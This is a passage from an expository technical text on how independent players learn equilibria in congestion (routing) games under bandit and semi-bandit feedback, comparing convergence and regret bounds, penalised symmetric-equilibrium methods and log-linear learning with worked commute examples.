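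In *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022) gave independent players the first method with a convergence bound that depends on the numbers of players and roads but not on the number of routes. They left open whether such a method could also guarantee each player low regret. In *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023) showed that a form of gradient descent has such a bound and also guarantees each player low regret.

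### Estimating the cost of an untried road

Suppose that in the three-driver commute the other two drivers always take the bridge. The third driver would need 12 minutes by bridge or 7 by tunnel, and takes the tunnel with probability 0.2. After each trip, the driver estimates the time on the road taken by dividing the observed time by the probability of taking that road, and enters zero for the other road. On a tunnel day, the estimates are 7/0.2 = 35 minutes for the tunnel and 0 for the bridge. On a bridge day, they are 12/0.8 = 15 minutes for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel.

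These estimates are right on average. The tunnel's estimate is 35 on one day in five and zero on the others, so it averages 7. The bridge's is 15 on four days in five and zero on the other, so it averages 12. Dividing by the probability makes up for the days when the driver learns nothing about a road.

A single day's estimates can be badly wrong, though. On a tunnel day, the tunnel seems to take 35 minutes longer than the bridge, although it is 5 minutes faster. The estimates get noisier the less often the driver uses a road. With a tunnel probability of 0.01, the estimate would be 700 on one day in a hundred and zero on the rest. In general, the average squared estimate for a road with cost *c* and probability *x* is c²/x, which grows without limit as *x* approaches zero.

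### From road probabilities to a route

Panageas and colleagues describe a driver's strategy by the probability of using each road, which takes 38 numbers in the chain instead of 524,288. The probabilities of the roads leaving the origin must add up to 1, and at every junction along the way the driver must be as likely to arrive as to leave. The driver's expected cost is the sum over all roads of the probability of using the road times its expected cost to someone who uses it, so the driver's strategy affects that cost only through the road probabilities.

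In each round, every driver does the following:

1. Split the road probabilities into a few routes, each with its own probability, and draw one of them.
2. Drive that route and compute an estimate for every road.
3. Subtract the step size γ times the estimate from each road's probability.
4. Move to the nearest consistent set of road probabilities in which every usable road has at least a minimum probability μ.

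To split the probabilities, the driver finds the road with the smallest positive probability and picks any route through it along roads that still have probability left. The driver assigns that smallest probability to the route, subtracts it from each road on the route, and repeats. For example, suppose a chain has two links, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for roads A and B on the first link and 0.6 and 0.4 for roads C and D on the second. B has the smallest probability, so the route B–D gets 0.3, which leaves 0.1 on D. The route A–D then gets 0.1, and A–C gets the remaining 0.6. Each pass reduces at least one road's probability to zero, so there are never more routes than roads. The driver never takes B–C, but this doesn't change anyone's expected cost, because a road's expected cost depends only on how likely each driver is to use it.

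The commute shows why the floor μ is necessary. With γ = 0.01, taking the tunnel lowers its probability from 0.2 to −0.15, and the nearest valid probabilities are 0.025 for the tunnel and 0.975 for the bridge. The driver would then take the tunnel about once in 40 trips, and the next time they did, its estimated cost would be 280. A floor of 0.1 would keep the tunnel's probability at 0.1 instead. Taking the bridge raises the tunnel's probability to 0.275. Without the floor, the tunnel's probability rises by 0.025 on average, exactly as it would under gradient descent with the true costs.

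A constant floor on the probability of using each road would force drivers to keep taking bad roads, so Panageas and colleagues let the floor shrink as t^(−1/5) in round *t*.

### The players' joint step

On average, a road's estimate equals the expected cost to a driver who uses it, given the other players' current probabilities, and that cost is the slope of the expected potential Φ. As with full feedback, the players together take a gradient step on Φ, but now with random errors that average zero, so the process is stochastic gradient descent. Step 4 is consistent with this because each player's constraints involve only their own probabilities. When each player moves to their own nearest permitted point, the players together move to the nearest permitted joint point.

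The rate of convergence follows from a balance between progress and noise. Let *g* be the size of the downhill slope still available to the players. It is zero at an equilibrium, and it limits how much any player could save, apart from the effect of the floor and factors that depend on the size of the game. A step lowers Φ by about γg² on average, while the noise raises it by at most a multiple of γ²/μ. Panageas and colleagues use γ = t^(−3/5), so with their floor the noise term is proportional to 1/t and adds up to about ln T over T rounds.

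Since Φ cannot fall below zero, the total of γg² over all rounds is also at most about ln T. No step is smaller than T^(−3/5), so the total of g² is at most about T^(3/5) · ln T. Ignoring the logarithm, the average of g² is about T^(−2/5), so *g* is typically about T^(−1/5). The floor makes the players worse off by a similar amount, because it makes them take bad roads with a probability that shrinks as T^(−1/5). Halving the average deviation gain therefore takes about 2⁵ = 32 times as many rounds.

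### What the different methods guarantee

Cui and colleagues reduce the noise by having each player repeat the same mixed strategy for a block of rounds and estimate the road costs from the whole block. The player then finds the best single route under these estimates and shifts a fraction of their probability to it, which is known as the Frank–Wolfe method. Each player also mixes in a fixed exploration strategy, chosen so that the noise in any route's estimated cost depends on the number of roads, not the number of routes.

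*Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) also uses Frank–Wolfe but updates after every round. Players blend each new estimate into a running average, which stays useful because strategies change slowly. Frank–Wolfe avoids step 4's search for the nearest permitted point, which can take a lot of computation. But the paper treats each route as a separate strategy, so its bounds grow with the number of routes. It outlines an extension to road probabilities that would remove this dependence.

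The table uses *n* for the number of players and *m* for the number of roads, and leaves out constants and logarithms. It counts the rounds needed to bring the average deviation gain down to ε. The regret bounds hold whatever the other players do.

| Method | What players see | Rounds | Regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Each road used | n¹²m⁹/ε⁶ | No guarantee |
| Cui and colleagues | Total only | n¹²m¹²/ε⁶ | No guarantee |
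| Panageas and colleagues | Each road used | n^6.5 · m⁷/ε⁵ | m² · T^(4/5) |
| Dadi and colleagues (below) | Total only | n^13.5 · m¹³/ε⁵ | m^5.5 · T^(4/5) |
| Dong and colleagues | Total only | 1/ε⁵, times a power of the number of routes | T^(4/5), times the number of routes |

Suppose three drivers share three roads, each with a cost of at most 1, and ε is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the first bound is about 10 quadrillion rounds and the bound from Panageas and colleagues is about 280 billion, or some 750 million years of daily commuting. The second bound holds only if players set their steps and floors using *n* and *m*. If they don't know these numbers, the bound rises to n^7.5 · m^12.5/ε⁵, which is about 350 trillion. These bounds grow as a fixed power of the size of the game, whereas bounds for earlier methods grew with the number of routes. They don't predict how long real players would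 take.

According to Panageas and colleagues, Cui and colleagues' update takes time and memory proportional to the number of routes, so it is impractical on the chain. Panageas and colleagues' own update takes polynomial time if a short list of constraints describes the permitted road probabilities, as it does for road networks without directed cycles.

The regret guarantee gives selfish players only a weak reason to adopt the method. Other algorithms for the same feedback keep regret to about m√T, though nobody has shown that players who all use them reach a Nash equilibrium. After a million rounds, ignoring the factors of *m*, average regret is about 0.06 under the T^(4/5) bound and 0.001 under the √T bound. Panageas and colleagues can improve their method's regret bound to T^(3/4) with smaller steps and a different floor, but the deviation gain then shrinks only as T^(−1/8), so halving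 it takes 256 times as many rounds. Methods based on exponential weights, such as the one in *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (2023), can approach equilibrium quickly, but Dong and colleagues note that they need suitable starting strategies.

Pooling information would help far more than any of these refinements. Cui and colleagues also consider a navigation service that records the travel times of all its users. It estimates each road's travel time at each load, lowering the estimate for loads it has rarely observed. It then computes an equilibrium from these optimistic estimates and routes the drivers accordingly. If a road is in fact fast at a rarely observed load, the drivers benefit, and if not, the new data correct the estimate. The bound is nm²/ε² rounds, or about 2,700 for the three drivers.

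### When drivers know only the total

If a driver knows only the total time of a trip, they cannot compute an estimate for each road by division. Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, instead fit road costs to the totals. Let *p* be a list with a 1 for each road on the chosen route and a 0 for every other road, and let *M* be the table that gives, for each pair of roads, the probability that the driver's route includes both. The estimate is

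ĉ = (total cost) · M⁺p,

where M⁺ is the inverse of *M*, or its nearest equivalent if *M* has no inverse.

These estimates can be wrong for individual roads. In the commute, with the other two drivers on the bridge, the true costs are 12 minutes for the bridge, 7 for the tunnel and 6 for Station Road, while the estimates average 7⅔, 2⅔ and 10⅓. Every trip includes Station Road, so the driver can never separate its cost from that of the crossings. But the estimates add up to the correct totals, 18 minutes for the route by bridge and 13 for the route by tunnel, and the driver needs only these totals to choose between routes.

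A floor on each road's probability no longer ensures enough exploration. On the chain of two links, a driver who alternates at random between A–C and B–D uses every road half the time but cannot work out the cost of A–D from the two totals. Dadi and colleagues have each driver reserve some probability for a small set of routes called a barycentric spanner, which Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg introduced in 2004. Every other route is a combination of these routes with coefficients between −1 and 1, or within slightly wider bounds, so errors in their costs are not greatly magnified. The routes A–C, B–C and B–D form a spanner on the two-link chain, because the cost of A–D is that of A–C plus B–D minus B–C. On the chain with 524,288 routes, a spanner of 20 routes is enough.

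Dadi and colleagues found a fast way to construct a spanner for networks without directed cycles. At each junction after the origin, they mark one outgoing road as the default. They then build one route for each non-default road. The route reaches that road through the latest earlier non-default road that leads to it, then follows the defaults to the destination. With this construction, the whole method runs in polynomial time on these networks, but it may take exponential time in general congestion games.

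The bound is higher when players see less. Dadi and colleagues give inconsistent exponents for it, with *m* to the power 9 or 13, *n* to the power 13 or 13.5, and regret proportional to either m^2.8 or m^5.5, but they always give the same dependence on ε and T. With the exponents in the table, the bound is lower than that of Cui and colleagues only if ε is below about 1/(n^1.5 · m), which is 0.06 for the three drivers and 0.0003 for 20 drivers on the 38 roads of the chain. The method mainly adds the regret guarantee and fast computation on acyclic networks.

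### Why the guarantees cover most rounds

All these bounds for independent players limit the largest gain any player could get by deviating, averaged over rounds. They therefore guarantee only that the strategies in some round are close to equilibrium, which is called best-iterate convergence. Cui and colleagues call the sum of these gains the Nash regret. Unlike ordinary regret, which compares play with one fixed route for the whole period, Nash regret compares each round's strategy with the best response in that round.

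As with full feedback, the proofs limit how often large deviation gains occur but not when, and the noise can now raise Φ in any round. If the average gain is at most 0.001, a round picked at random has at least a 90 per cent chance of being a 0.01-equilibrium. An algorithm for computing an approximate equilibrium can therefore pick a random round. The players cannot easily tell whether a round is near equilibrium, because they don't see how long the other routes would have taken.

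Averaging the strategies over time does not solve the problem. Suppose two players choose between two links that cost 0.25 and 0.35 times their load. The players always use different links, and each player spends half the rounds on each link. Every round is an equilibrium. But if both players use their average strategies, each choosing either link with probability one half, the first link costs a player 0.375 on average and the second 0.525, so either player could save 0.075 by always taking the first. For symmetric games, Michou and colleagues have since proved last-iterate convergence under semi-bandit feedback, with players who also observe the loads on the links they use.

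### Holding a strategy for an episode

Chen and Lu had earlier proposed a bandit method with a guarantee for every late round. They worried that an estimate that is right only on average can send a player in almost the opposite direction from the correct one, as the tunnel day illustrates. Their players therefore keep the same mixed strategy for a whole episode, and that strategy gives every route at least some minimum probability. At the end of the episode, each player averages the observed costs of each route and uses these averages in a step of mirror descent.

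The proof treats each player's probabilities as a flow of traffic, with each player contributing 1/n of a total load of 1. It uses Beckmann's potential, whose convexity makes a stronger result possible. While the potential is far above its minimum, each step lowers it despite the errors. Once the potential is near its minimum, a step can raise it only slightly, so it stays within a fixed distance Δ of the minimum in all later episodes.

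Δ does not shrink to zero, however long the players continue. Suppose ten players each use a road with probability one half, and the road's cost is the square of its load. The average load is 0.5, so the slope of Beckmann's potential is 0.5² = 0.25. But the load varies from day to day, and because the cost function curves upwards, busy days raise the average cost more than quiet days lower it, which brings the average to 0.275. A player who takes the road also adds their full share of 0.1 to its load, instead of the 0.05 they add on average, so the average cost they observe is 0.325.

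A longer episode only brings the player's average closer to 0.325. Chen and Lu show that the curvature error is at most Bm/(8n), where B is the largest second derivative of any cost function. In this example B is 2 and m is 1, so the bound is 0.025, which equals the actual curvature error. With linear costs the curvature error disappears, but the error from the player's own load remains. A road whose cost equals its load would cost a player who uses it 0.55 instead of 0.5. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so with a hundred players the observed cost in the first example would be 0.2575.

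The figure of 0.325 is the player's actual cost on the road, but it differs from the slope of Beckmann's potential, which describes drivers too small to affect congestion individually. The theorem therefore works best with many small players. Chen and Lu acknowledge that with few players or long routes the approximation may be too loose to be useful.

For *n* players who each choose one of *n* identical links, their bound on Δ shrinks as 1/n under gradient descent but does not shrink under multiplicative weights. The 1/n rate is optimistic because it relies on a step limit, from the later version of their paper, that can be too large. In this game a safe limit is *n* times smaller, and their formula then gives an error proportional to 1/√n. If each link's cost equals its load, the minimum of the potential is only about 1/(2n), so the guarantee still allows much more crowding than an even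 spread.

The time bound under gradient descent grows as n⁴. It also grows in proportion to the number of routes per player, because each player must sample every route separately. Cui and colleagues point out that this makes the bound exponential in the number of roads.

### Tests on networks

Panageas and colleagues tested their method on the chain with two roads per link, in games with 2, 5 and 20 players. They measured the largest share of travel time that any player could save by changing strategy. With two players, this share fell roughly as t^(−1/2), much faster than the t^(−1/5) in the theorem. This rate is for the players' average strategies, which the theorem does not cover, but players could also save little by changing their last-round strategies. Regret grew more slowly than time, as the theorem predicts. The chain is a convenient test because it has many routes, but unlike in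 a real road network with interlocking detours, drivers on one link don't affect travel times on the others.

In the experiment of Dong and colleagues, eight players repeatedly choose among four facilities rather than roads. They do best by gathering at the same ones, but if more than four choose the same facility, the game enters a "distancing" state with much higher penalties. To leave it, they must spread out until no facility has more than two players. After 150 updates, each using ten 20-step runs of the game, the players had learned the best arrangement in both states. Their strategies also settled faster than with projected gradient descent. Dong and colleagues measured speed by the distance to each method's own final strategy, which shows how soon play stopped changing but not how close it was to equilibrium along the way.

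## Identical players who settle on the same mixed strategy

The semi-bandit methods described so far keep players near equilibrium in most rounds, but any particular round can still be far from it. Michou and colleagues bound the expected distance from equilibrium in every round, for games in which all players are alike. The players have the same permitted strategies, like drivers who all make the same trip, and the cost of every road must rise with each extra user. After a trip, a player learns the cost and the load of each road they used. (A player who knows the cost functions can work out the load from the cost.)

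The target is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which all players choose roads with the same probabilities. Each of these games has exactly one such equilibrium. In the game of two balls and two bins, both players choose a bin by tossing a fair coin.

Ordinary learning rules tend to leave a shared mixed equilibrium, as gradient descent leaves the saddle of the two-link potential. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves that under a large family of no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, an equilibrium reliably attracts nearby play only if it is strict, meaning that any player who switched alone would do worse. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because a player who randomises is indifferent between the routes they use.

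Players could still reach the symmetric equilibrium if they stayed identical. Anagnostides and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on regret matching that players who start with the same strategy and see the same expected costs make the same update in every round. Together, they act like a single player who minimises the potential over symmetric states. Players stop being identical when they learn from their own trips, because two drivers who draw different routes get different cost estimates and update their strategies differently. Gradient descent then widens the difference.

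### A penalty on disagreement

Suppose the two players use link A with probabilities p = ½ + a + d and q = ½ + a − d. The number *a* is their common bias towards A, and *d* is half the difference between them. The expected potential is then

Φ = 2.5 + 2a² − 2d².

This is the saddle again, curving upwards in *a* and downwards in *d*.

Φ is strongly convex over the symmetric states in every game that meets the conditions. When *n* players all use road *e* with the same probability, the second derivative of Φ/n with respect to that probability is (n − 1) times the expected increase in the road's cost from one more user, and every such increase is positive. Φ therefore has one lowest point among the symmetric states, and that point is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

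To remove the downward curve, Michou and colleagues add a penalty,

(ρ/2) · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where xᵢ lists player *i*'s road probabilities, x̄ is the average over all players and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-link game the penalty equals 2ρd², so the sum is

Φ + penalty = 2.5 + 2a² + 2(ρ − 1)d².

The curvature in the direction of disagreement, per unit of distance between strategies, changes from −1 to ρ − 1, while the curvature in the direction of agreement stays at 1. With ρ = 2, the saddle becomes a round bowl whose lowest point is where both players choose each link with probability 1/2, and the outcome where they choose different links scores 3 instead of 2.

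When there are too many players and roads to draw the bowl, we can still find its lowest point by symmetry. The sum of Φ and the penalty is strongly convex, so it has only one minimum. Swapping the names of two players changes neither Φ nor the penalty, so it can't move the minimum, and all players must use the same probabilities there. The penalty is zero at every symmetric state, so the minimum is the symmetric state with the lowest Φ. The slope of the penalty is also zero there, so the penalty does not shift the equilibrium.

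If costs are linear, ρ only has to exceed the steepest slope. For other costs, let δ and Δ be the smallest and largest increases in a road's cost from one extra user. Then ρ must exceed

δ + (n/2)(Δ − δ)

for every road. If ten players share roads whose cost is the square of the load, δ is 3 and Δ is 19, so ρ must be above 83, on roads that never cost more than 100. Players therefore need to know in advance how many they are and how sharply costs can rise.

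### What each player does

A player cannot see the other players' probabilities, but the loads reveal enough about them. In each round, every player does the following:

1. Mix an internal set of road probabilities with a fixed exploration strategy that uses every road, giving exploration a weight γ.
2. Draw a route from the mixture, and observe the cost and load of each road on it.
3. Estimate every road's cost by dividing the observed cost by the probability of using the road, as in the earlier semi-bandit methods, and estimate the group's average use of the road from its load in the same way.
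4. Add to each road's estimated cost ρ times the player's own probability of using it minus the estimated average.
5. Take a gradient step with these adjusted costs from the internal probabilities, then move to the nearest permitted ones.

Suppose that in the two-link game the first player takes A with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3. When both take A, the first player estimates the second's probability of taking A as 1/0.6, or about 1.67. In all other rounds the estimate is zero. Both take A in 18 per cent of rounds, so the estimate averages 0.3, which is correct.

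Link A costs the first player 1.3 on average and link B costs 1.7. The first player uses A more than the average player does, so with ρ = 2 the adjusted cost of A rises to 1.6 and that of B falls to 1.4. The rule therefore moves this player towards B, even though B costs them more on average.

### How fast play approaches the equilibrium

Exploration shrinks as t^(−1/3) in round *t*, and the step size shrinks as 1/t. Michou and colleagues prove that, from any starting strategies, the expected squared distance from the symmetric equilibrium in every round is at most a constant times t^(−2/3). A player's deviation gain is at most proportional to the distance itself, so the expected gain is at most a constant times t^(−1/3). Halving this bound takes 8 times as many rounds, while halving the bound on average deviation gains from Panageas and colleagues takes 32 times as many. The players' strategies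 also converge to the equilibrium with probability 1.

The exponent comes from a balance between two errors. Let v be the expected squared distance of the internal probabilities from equilibrium and η the step size. Leaving out constants, each round gives

new v ≤ (1 − 2/t) · v + ηγ² + η²/γ.

The first term shrinks v because strong convexity pulls play towards the minimum, with a pull proportional to the distance from it. The second arises because players observe costs under the mixture they play, which differs from their internal probabilities by about γ. The third is noise, which grows as players explore less often.

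If η is proportional to 1/t and γ to t^(−b), the exploration error is proportional to t^(−(1+2b)) and the noise to t^(−(2−b)). Both are proportional to t^(−5/3) when b = 1/3. The pull removes about 2v/t per round, so v shrinks at the rate where this matches the errors, about t^(−2/3). The bound is weaker at b = 1/2, where the noise dominates and gives t^(−1/2), and at b = 1/5, where the exploration error dominates and gives t^(−2/5).

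The early mistakes fade because of the pull, which the unpenalised potential lacks.

The constants are large, although they depend on powers of the numbers of players and roads and not on the number of routes. In the two-link game, the largest possible gain from deviating is 1. With ρ = 2, uniform exploration and γ starting at 1, the formulas guarantee an expected gain below 0.1 only after about 3 billion rounds.

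Exploration alone can keep play this far from equilibrium. Suppose two players choose between link A, which costs its load, and link B, which costs 3 plus its load. B always costs at least 2 more, so both players take A at equilibrium. If half of all exploration goes to B, each player takes B with probability at least γ/2 and could lower its expected cost by at least γ by always taking A. If γ = t^(−1/3), the possible reduction is still at least 0.1 after 1,000 rounds. The proved rate is therefore the best possible for this exploration schedule, though another method might do better.

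Results for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, suggest that this is possible. In those games, the best expected rate for the last iterate is t^(−1/3) when players see only their own payoffs, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026). The paper's algorithm reaches t^(−1/2) when players also see their opponent's actions. Players in a congestion game get part of that information from the loads, but the proofs for zero-sum games don't carry over to a game with a saddle-shaped potential.

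A guarantee for every round is much stronger than one for a final round fixed in advance. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, note that in zero-sum games players could meet the weaker guarantee trivially by running any no-regret rule until the round before last, then playing their average strategies once. Their method instead has players use the running average in every round and reconstruct the costs they would have seen without averaging. The method requires a player's expected cost to be linear in the other players' joint strategies, which fails for nonlinear congestion costs. Even linear costs would not be enough, because in congestion games the average of several equilibria may not be an equilibrium.

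### What the symmetric equilibrium costs

The penalty provides this guarantee by steering play to an equilibrium that can be bad for everyone. In the two-link game, each player's average cost is 1.5 at this equilibrium, compared with 1 when the players use different links. Although their probabilities converge, the players still choose links at random and collide in half of all rounds. With *n* players and *n* links, each player's expected cost at the symmetric equilibrium is 2 − 1/n, which approaches twice the cost of having one player on each link as *n* grows.

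The same is true of the three-driver commute, where the roads are unequal. At the symmetric equilibrium, each driver takes the bridge with probability 7/12, and trips take 14⅔ minutes on average. At the pure equilibrium, two drivers take 14 minutes and one takes 13, so all three drivers have shorter trips than they average at the symmetric equilibrium.

*Nash Equilibria in Discrete Routing Games with Convex Latency Functions* (Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, 2004) shows that when identical players share identical parallel links and each link's cost equals its load, the equilibrium in which every player randomises over all links has the highest total cost of any equilibrium.

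Gradient descent without the penalty already settles which identical player gets which link, so the players' inability to decide this themselves is a weak reason to target the symmetric equilibrium. The symmetric equilibrium treats everyone equally in expectation, which may matter if the pure equilibria give some players much lower costs than others. Its main advantage is technical. Because there is only one target, a single convex function can guide all players towards it.

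### An opponent who does not follow the rule

Suppose the second player in the two-link game always takes A. The first player pays 2 on A and 1 on B, so they should always take B. Under the rule, the adjusted cost of A exceeds that of B by

1 − ρ(1 − p),

where *p* is the first player's probability of taking A. The 1 is the true difference in cost, and the other term pulls the player towards the opponent's strategy. The two cancel at p = 1 − 1/ρ, and Michou and colleagues prove that the player's expected probability converges to this value. Each visit to A costs 1 more than B would have, so the average regret tends to 1 − 1/ρ as well. The rule is therefore not a no-regret rule, whereas the earlier method of Panageas and colleagues keeps regret to about T^(4/5) against any opponents.

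A weaker penalty reduces the regret, but ρ must stay above 1 for the sum to be convex, and values close to 1 slow convergence. The table uses the paper's formulas for the two-link game, again with even exploration and γ starting at 1. The last column assumes both players follow the rule.

| ρ | Long-run average regret against an opponent who always takes A | Rounds until the bound on the deviation gain reaches 0.1 |
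|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 750 billion |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 billion |
| 10 | 0.9 | 230 billion |

At ρ = 2, the player stops responding to the opponent. The true cost difference between A and B is 2q − 1, where *q* is the opponent's probability of taking A, and the penalty adds 2(p − q), which leaves 2p − 1. The player therefore drifts towards taking each link with probability 1/2. With a larger ρ, the player moves towards whichever link the opponent uses more, even though that link is more crowded.

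An opponent can exploit this rule if ρ is below 2. Someone who always takes A against a player who follows the rule has an average cost of 2 − 1/ρ, which is then less than the 1.5 they would incur by following the rule themselves. If ρ is above 2, always taking A gives them an average cost above 1.5.

The strongest reason for a player to adopt the rule is that everyone else already has. When all players use it, each one's expected regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), and once play is near the symmetric equilibrium, nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone. Before play gets there, however, the rule moves players towards links that are worse for them. In the two-link game, both players would also end up better off if they dropped the penalty together. The rule therefore suits devices whose designer can set ρ for all of them better than it suits drivers who act in their own interest.

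Michou and colleagues suggest a safeguard from Cai and colleagues, in which each player monitors their own regret by comparing the total cost they have incurred with the lowest estimated total for any single route. If the difference after *k* rounds exceeds a threshold of order k^(2/3), the player permanently drops the penalty and switches to plain gradient descent on the estimated costs. After *s* further rounds, exploration is proportional to s^(−1/3) and the step size to s^(−2/3). The standard calculation for gradient descent then gives a regret of order T^(2/3) from the switch onwards, whatever the opponents do.

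They give no theorem for the combined rule, and the alarm is less reliable than in its original setting. Cai and colleagues' players see the cost of every strategy, and their regret cannot pass the threshold if everyone follows the rule. With semi-bandit feedback, regret is bounded only in expectation, so an unlucky run could set off a false alarm. That player would abandon the penalty for good, leaving the others with an opponent who no longer follows the rule.

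A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the response to an opponent who isn't following the rule. In the two-link game with ρ = 2, the proved bound on expected regret when both players follow the rule is about 215 · k^(2/3). If a player used this bound as the threshold against an opponent who always takes A, they would lose 0.5 per round for about 80 million rounds before switching.

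## Players who sometimes choose a worse route

Chen and Lu note that best responses do not select among equilibria. In the detour game, best responses can leave both players on their detours. With finitely many players, the potential can have several local minima, unlike Beckmann's convex potential, and a player must occasionally take a worse route to get out of one.

### Log-linear learning

In log-linear learning, also called logit dynamics, one randomly chosen player revises their route at each step while everyone else keeps theirs. The chosen player takes route *r* with probability proportional to e^(−βcᵣ), where cᵣ is the cost the player would face on that route given the others' current routes. If β is 0, all routes are equally likely. As β grows, the rule approaches a best response.

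Suppose both players in the detour game take their detours and β is 5. A player who revises compares a cost of 1.8 on the detour with 2 on the short route, and switches with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If both take their short routes, the player compares a cost of 1 on the short route with 2.4 on the detour, and switches with probability 1/(1 + e⁷), or about 0.0009. Players are therefore less likely to switch to a worse route when it adds more to their cost.

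Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces this model of choice to Thurstone in 1927 and dates its use for strategic interaction to his own 1993 work. He lists random experimentation, random preferences and limited rationality as reasons for it. Players who misjudge costs also choose with exactly these probabilities if their error about each route follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution and they take the route that seems to have the lowest cost. A β of 5 corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

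### Why play favours low potential

Take two states, *s* and *s′*, that differ only in the route of player *i*. Play moves from *s* to *s′* if chance picks player *i*, who then chooses the route in *s′*. The probability of that choice is e^(−βcᵢ(s′)) divided by the sum of such terms over all of the player's routes. The sum is the same for the reverse move, because nobody else's route differs between the two states. It cancels, and since the player's change in cost equals the change in Φ,

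P(s → s′) / P(s′ → s) = e^(−β[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]).

Now suppose that play spends a share

π(s) = e^(−βΦ(s)) / Z

of its time in each state, where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Then π(s)P(s → s′) equals π(s′)P(s′ → s), so play makes each switch as often in one direction as in the other. This property, called detailed balance, means that revisions leave the shares unchanged. Play can get from any state to any other, so only one set of shares has this stability, and play approaches it in the long run from every start. Physicists call it the Gibbs distribution.

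In the detour game with β = 5, both players take their short routes 99.6 per cent of the time and both take detours 0.25 per cent of the time. Each of the other two states occurs 0.09 per cent of the time. A state whose potential is *d* above the minimum occurs at most a fraction e^(−βd) of the time, so when β is large, players spend most of their time at the global minima of the potential.

A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the system spends in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced this concept to evolutionary game theory in 1990. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) recounts that under log-linear learning in a potential game, the only stochastically stable states are the global optima of the potential.

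Blume proved that the log-linear rule satisfies detailed balance if and only if the game has a potential. It is enough to check loops of four switches, in which one player changes route, another does too, and then both change back in the same order. Detailed balance requires the switching players' cost changes to add up to zero around every such loop. If the game has a potential Φ, they do, because each cost change equals the change in Φ and the loop ends with the same routes it started with.

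How much time players spend at each equilibrium also depends on how they make mistakes. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied players who choose a best reply to incomplete information about past play and occasionally err. When errors are very rare, these players typically play one equilibrium of a coordination game almost all of the time. But if players in the detour game err with the same small probability however much worse the chosen route is, they spend about half their time at each equilibrium. One mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, and the one they reach next depends only on who revises first. Shah and Shin (2010), in *Dynamics in Congestion Games*, note that critics have long objected to how sensitive such results are to the model of error.

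### How the better equilibrium lasts

Best-response play eventually reaches an equilibrium and stays there, but play under log-linear learning never settles permanently. With β = 5, players leave the better equilibrium of the detour game about 900 times in a million revisions. They return after about five revisions on average, and in roughly two out of five departures they visit the worse equilibrium before returning. Players therefore maintain the better equilibrium only in the sense that they leave it rarely and briefly.

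Raising β makes departures rarer, but it also makes players slower to leave the worse equilibrium.

| β | Share of time at the better equilibrium | Average revisions to get there from the worse one | Average revisions before leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 8 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 99.999% | 18 | 1.2 million |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 44,000 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

To leave the worse equilibrium, players must raise the potential from 3.2 to 3.4. For large β this takes about 3 + 2e^(0.2β) revisions, which is exponential in β times this 0.2 increase.

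### Mixing times

The mixing time is the number of revisions after which, from any start, the probabilities of the states are close to the Gibbs distribution. The usual standard is that no event's probability differs by more than ¼. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, proved that for *n* players with at most *k* routes each, in any potential game, it is at most

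2*kn* · e^(βR) · (ln 4 + βR + *n* ln *k*),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest potential. In the detour game with β = 5, this gives about 86,000 revisions, while the true figure is 11.

For large β they found the much more precise result that the mixing time grows roughly as e^(βζ). For every pair of states where the second has no higher potential than the first, some path between them climbs least above the starting potential, and ζ is the largest of these climbs. In the detour game ζ is 0.2. The climb can consist of many small steps. Auletta and colleagues constructed games in which no single switch changes Φ by much, yet the mixing time is exponential in the whole range of Φ, because players have to make many small mistakes in a row.

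These results imply that greater accuracy takes longer to reach. Suppose a rival local minimum lies *g* above the global one, and escaping it requires a climb of *h*. The players spend a share of about e^(−βg) of their time at the rival, and escaping takes about e^(βh) revisions. Cutting that share to *p* therefore takes a time proportional to (1/p)^(h/g). In the detour game h/g is only 1/6, so a tenfold cut takes about 1.5 times as long. If h/g were 10, the same cut would take ten billion times as long.

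The limit results of the 1990s don't establish how long players need, and Blume himself warned that the long run may be too long for economic purposes. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) sets out to bound the time for potential games in general. Such a bound is unlikely to be small in every game, because a global minimum of Φ is a pure equilibrium and finding even one pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

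Fast mixing is unhelpful when it happens because players choose routes almost at random. Auletta and colleagues proved that mixing takes time of order *n* ln *n* if β is below 1/(*n*δ) by some fixed factor, where δ is the most that one switch can change Φ. With 100 players, such a β makes a player's best route at most 1 per cent more likely than their worst.

The dilemma does not arise in a game with no barriers. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) studies a three-player congestion game in which each player pays 5 at the worst equilibrium and 2 at the best. A player who switches away from the worst equilibrium still pays 5, and the others then gain by switching too. Play can therefore reach the best equilibrium without anyone choosing a worse route, and the mixing time stays bounded however large β is.

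### Large numbers of players

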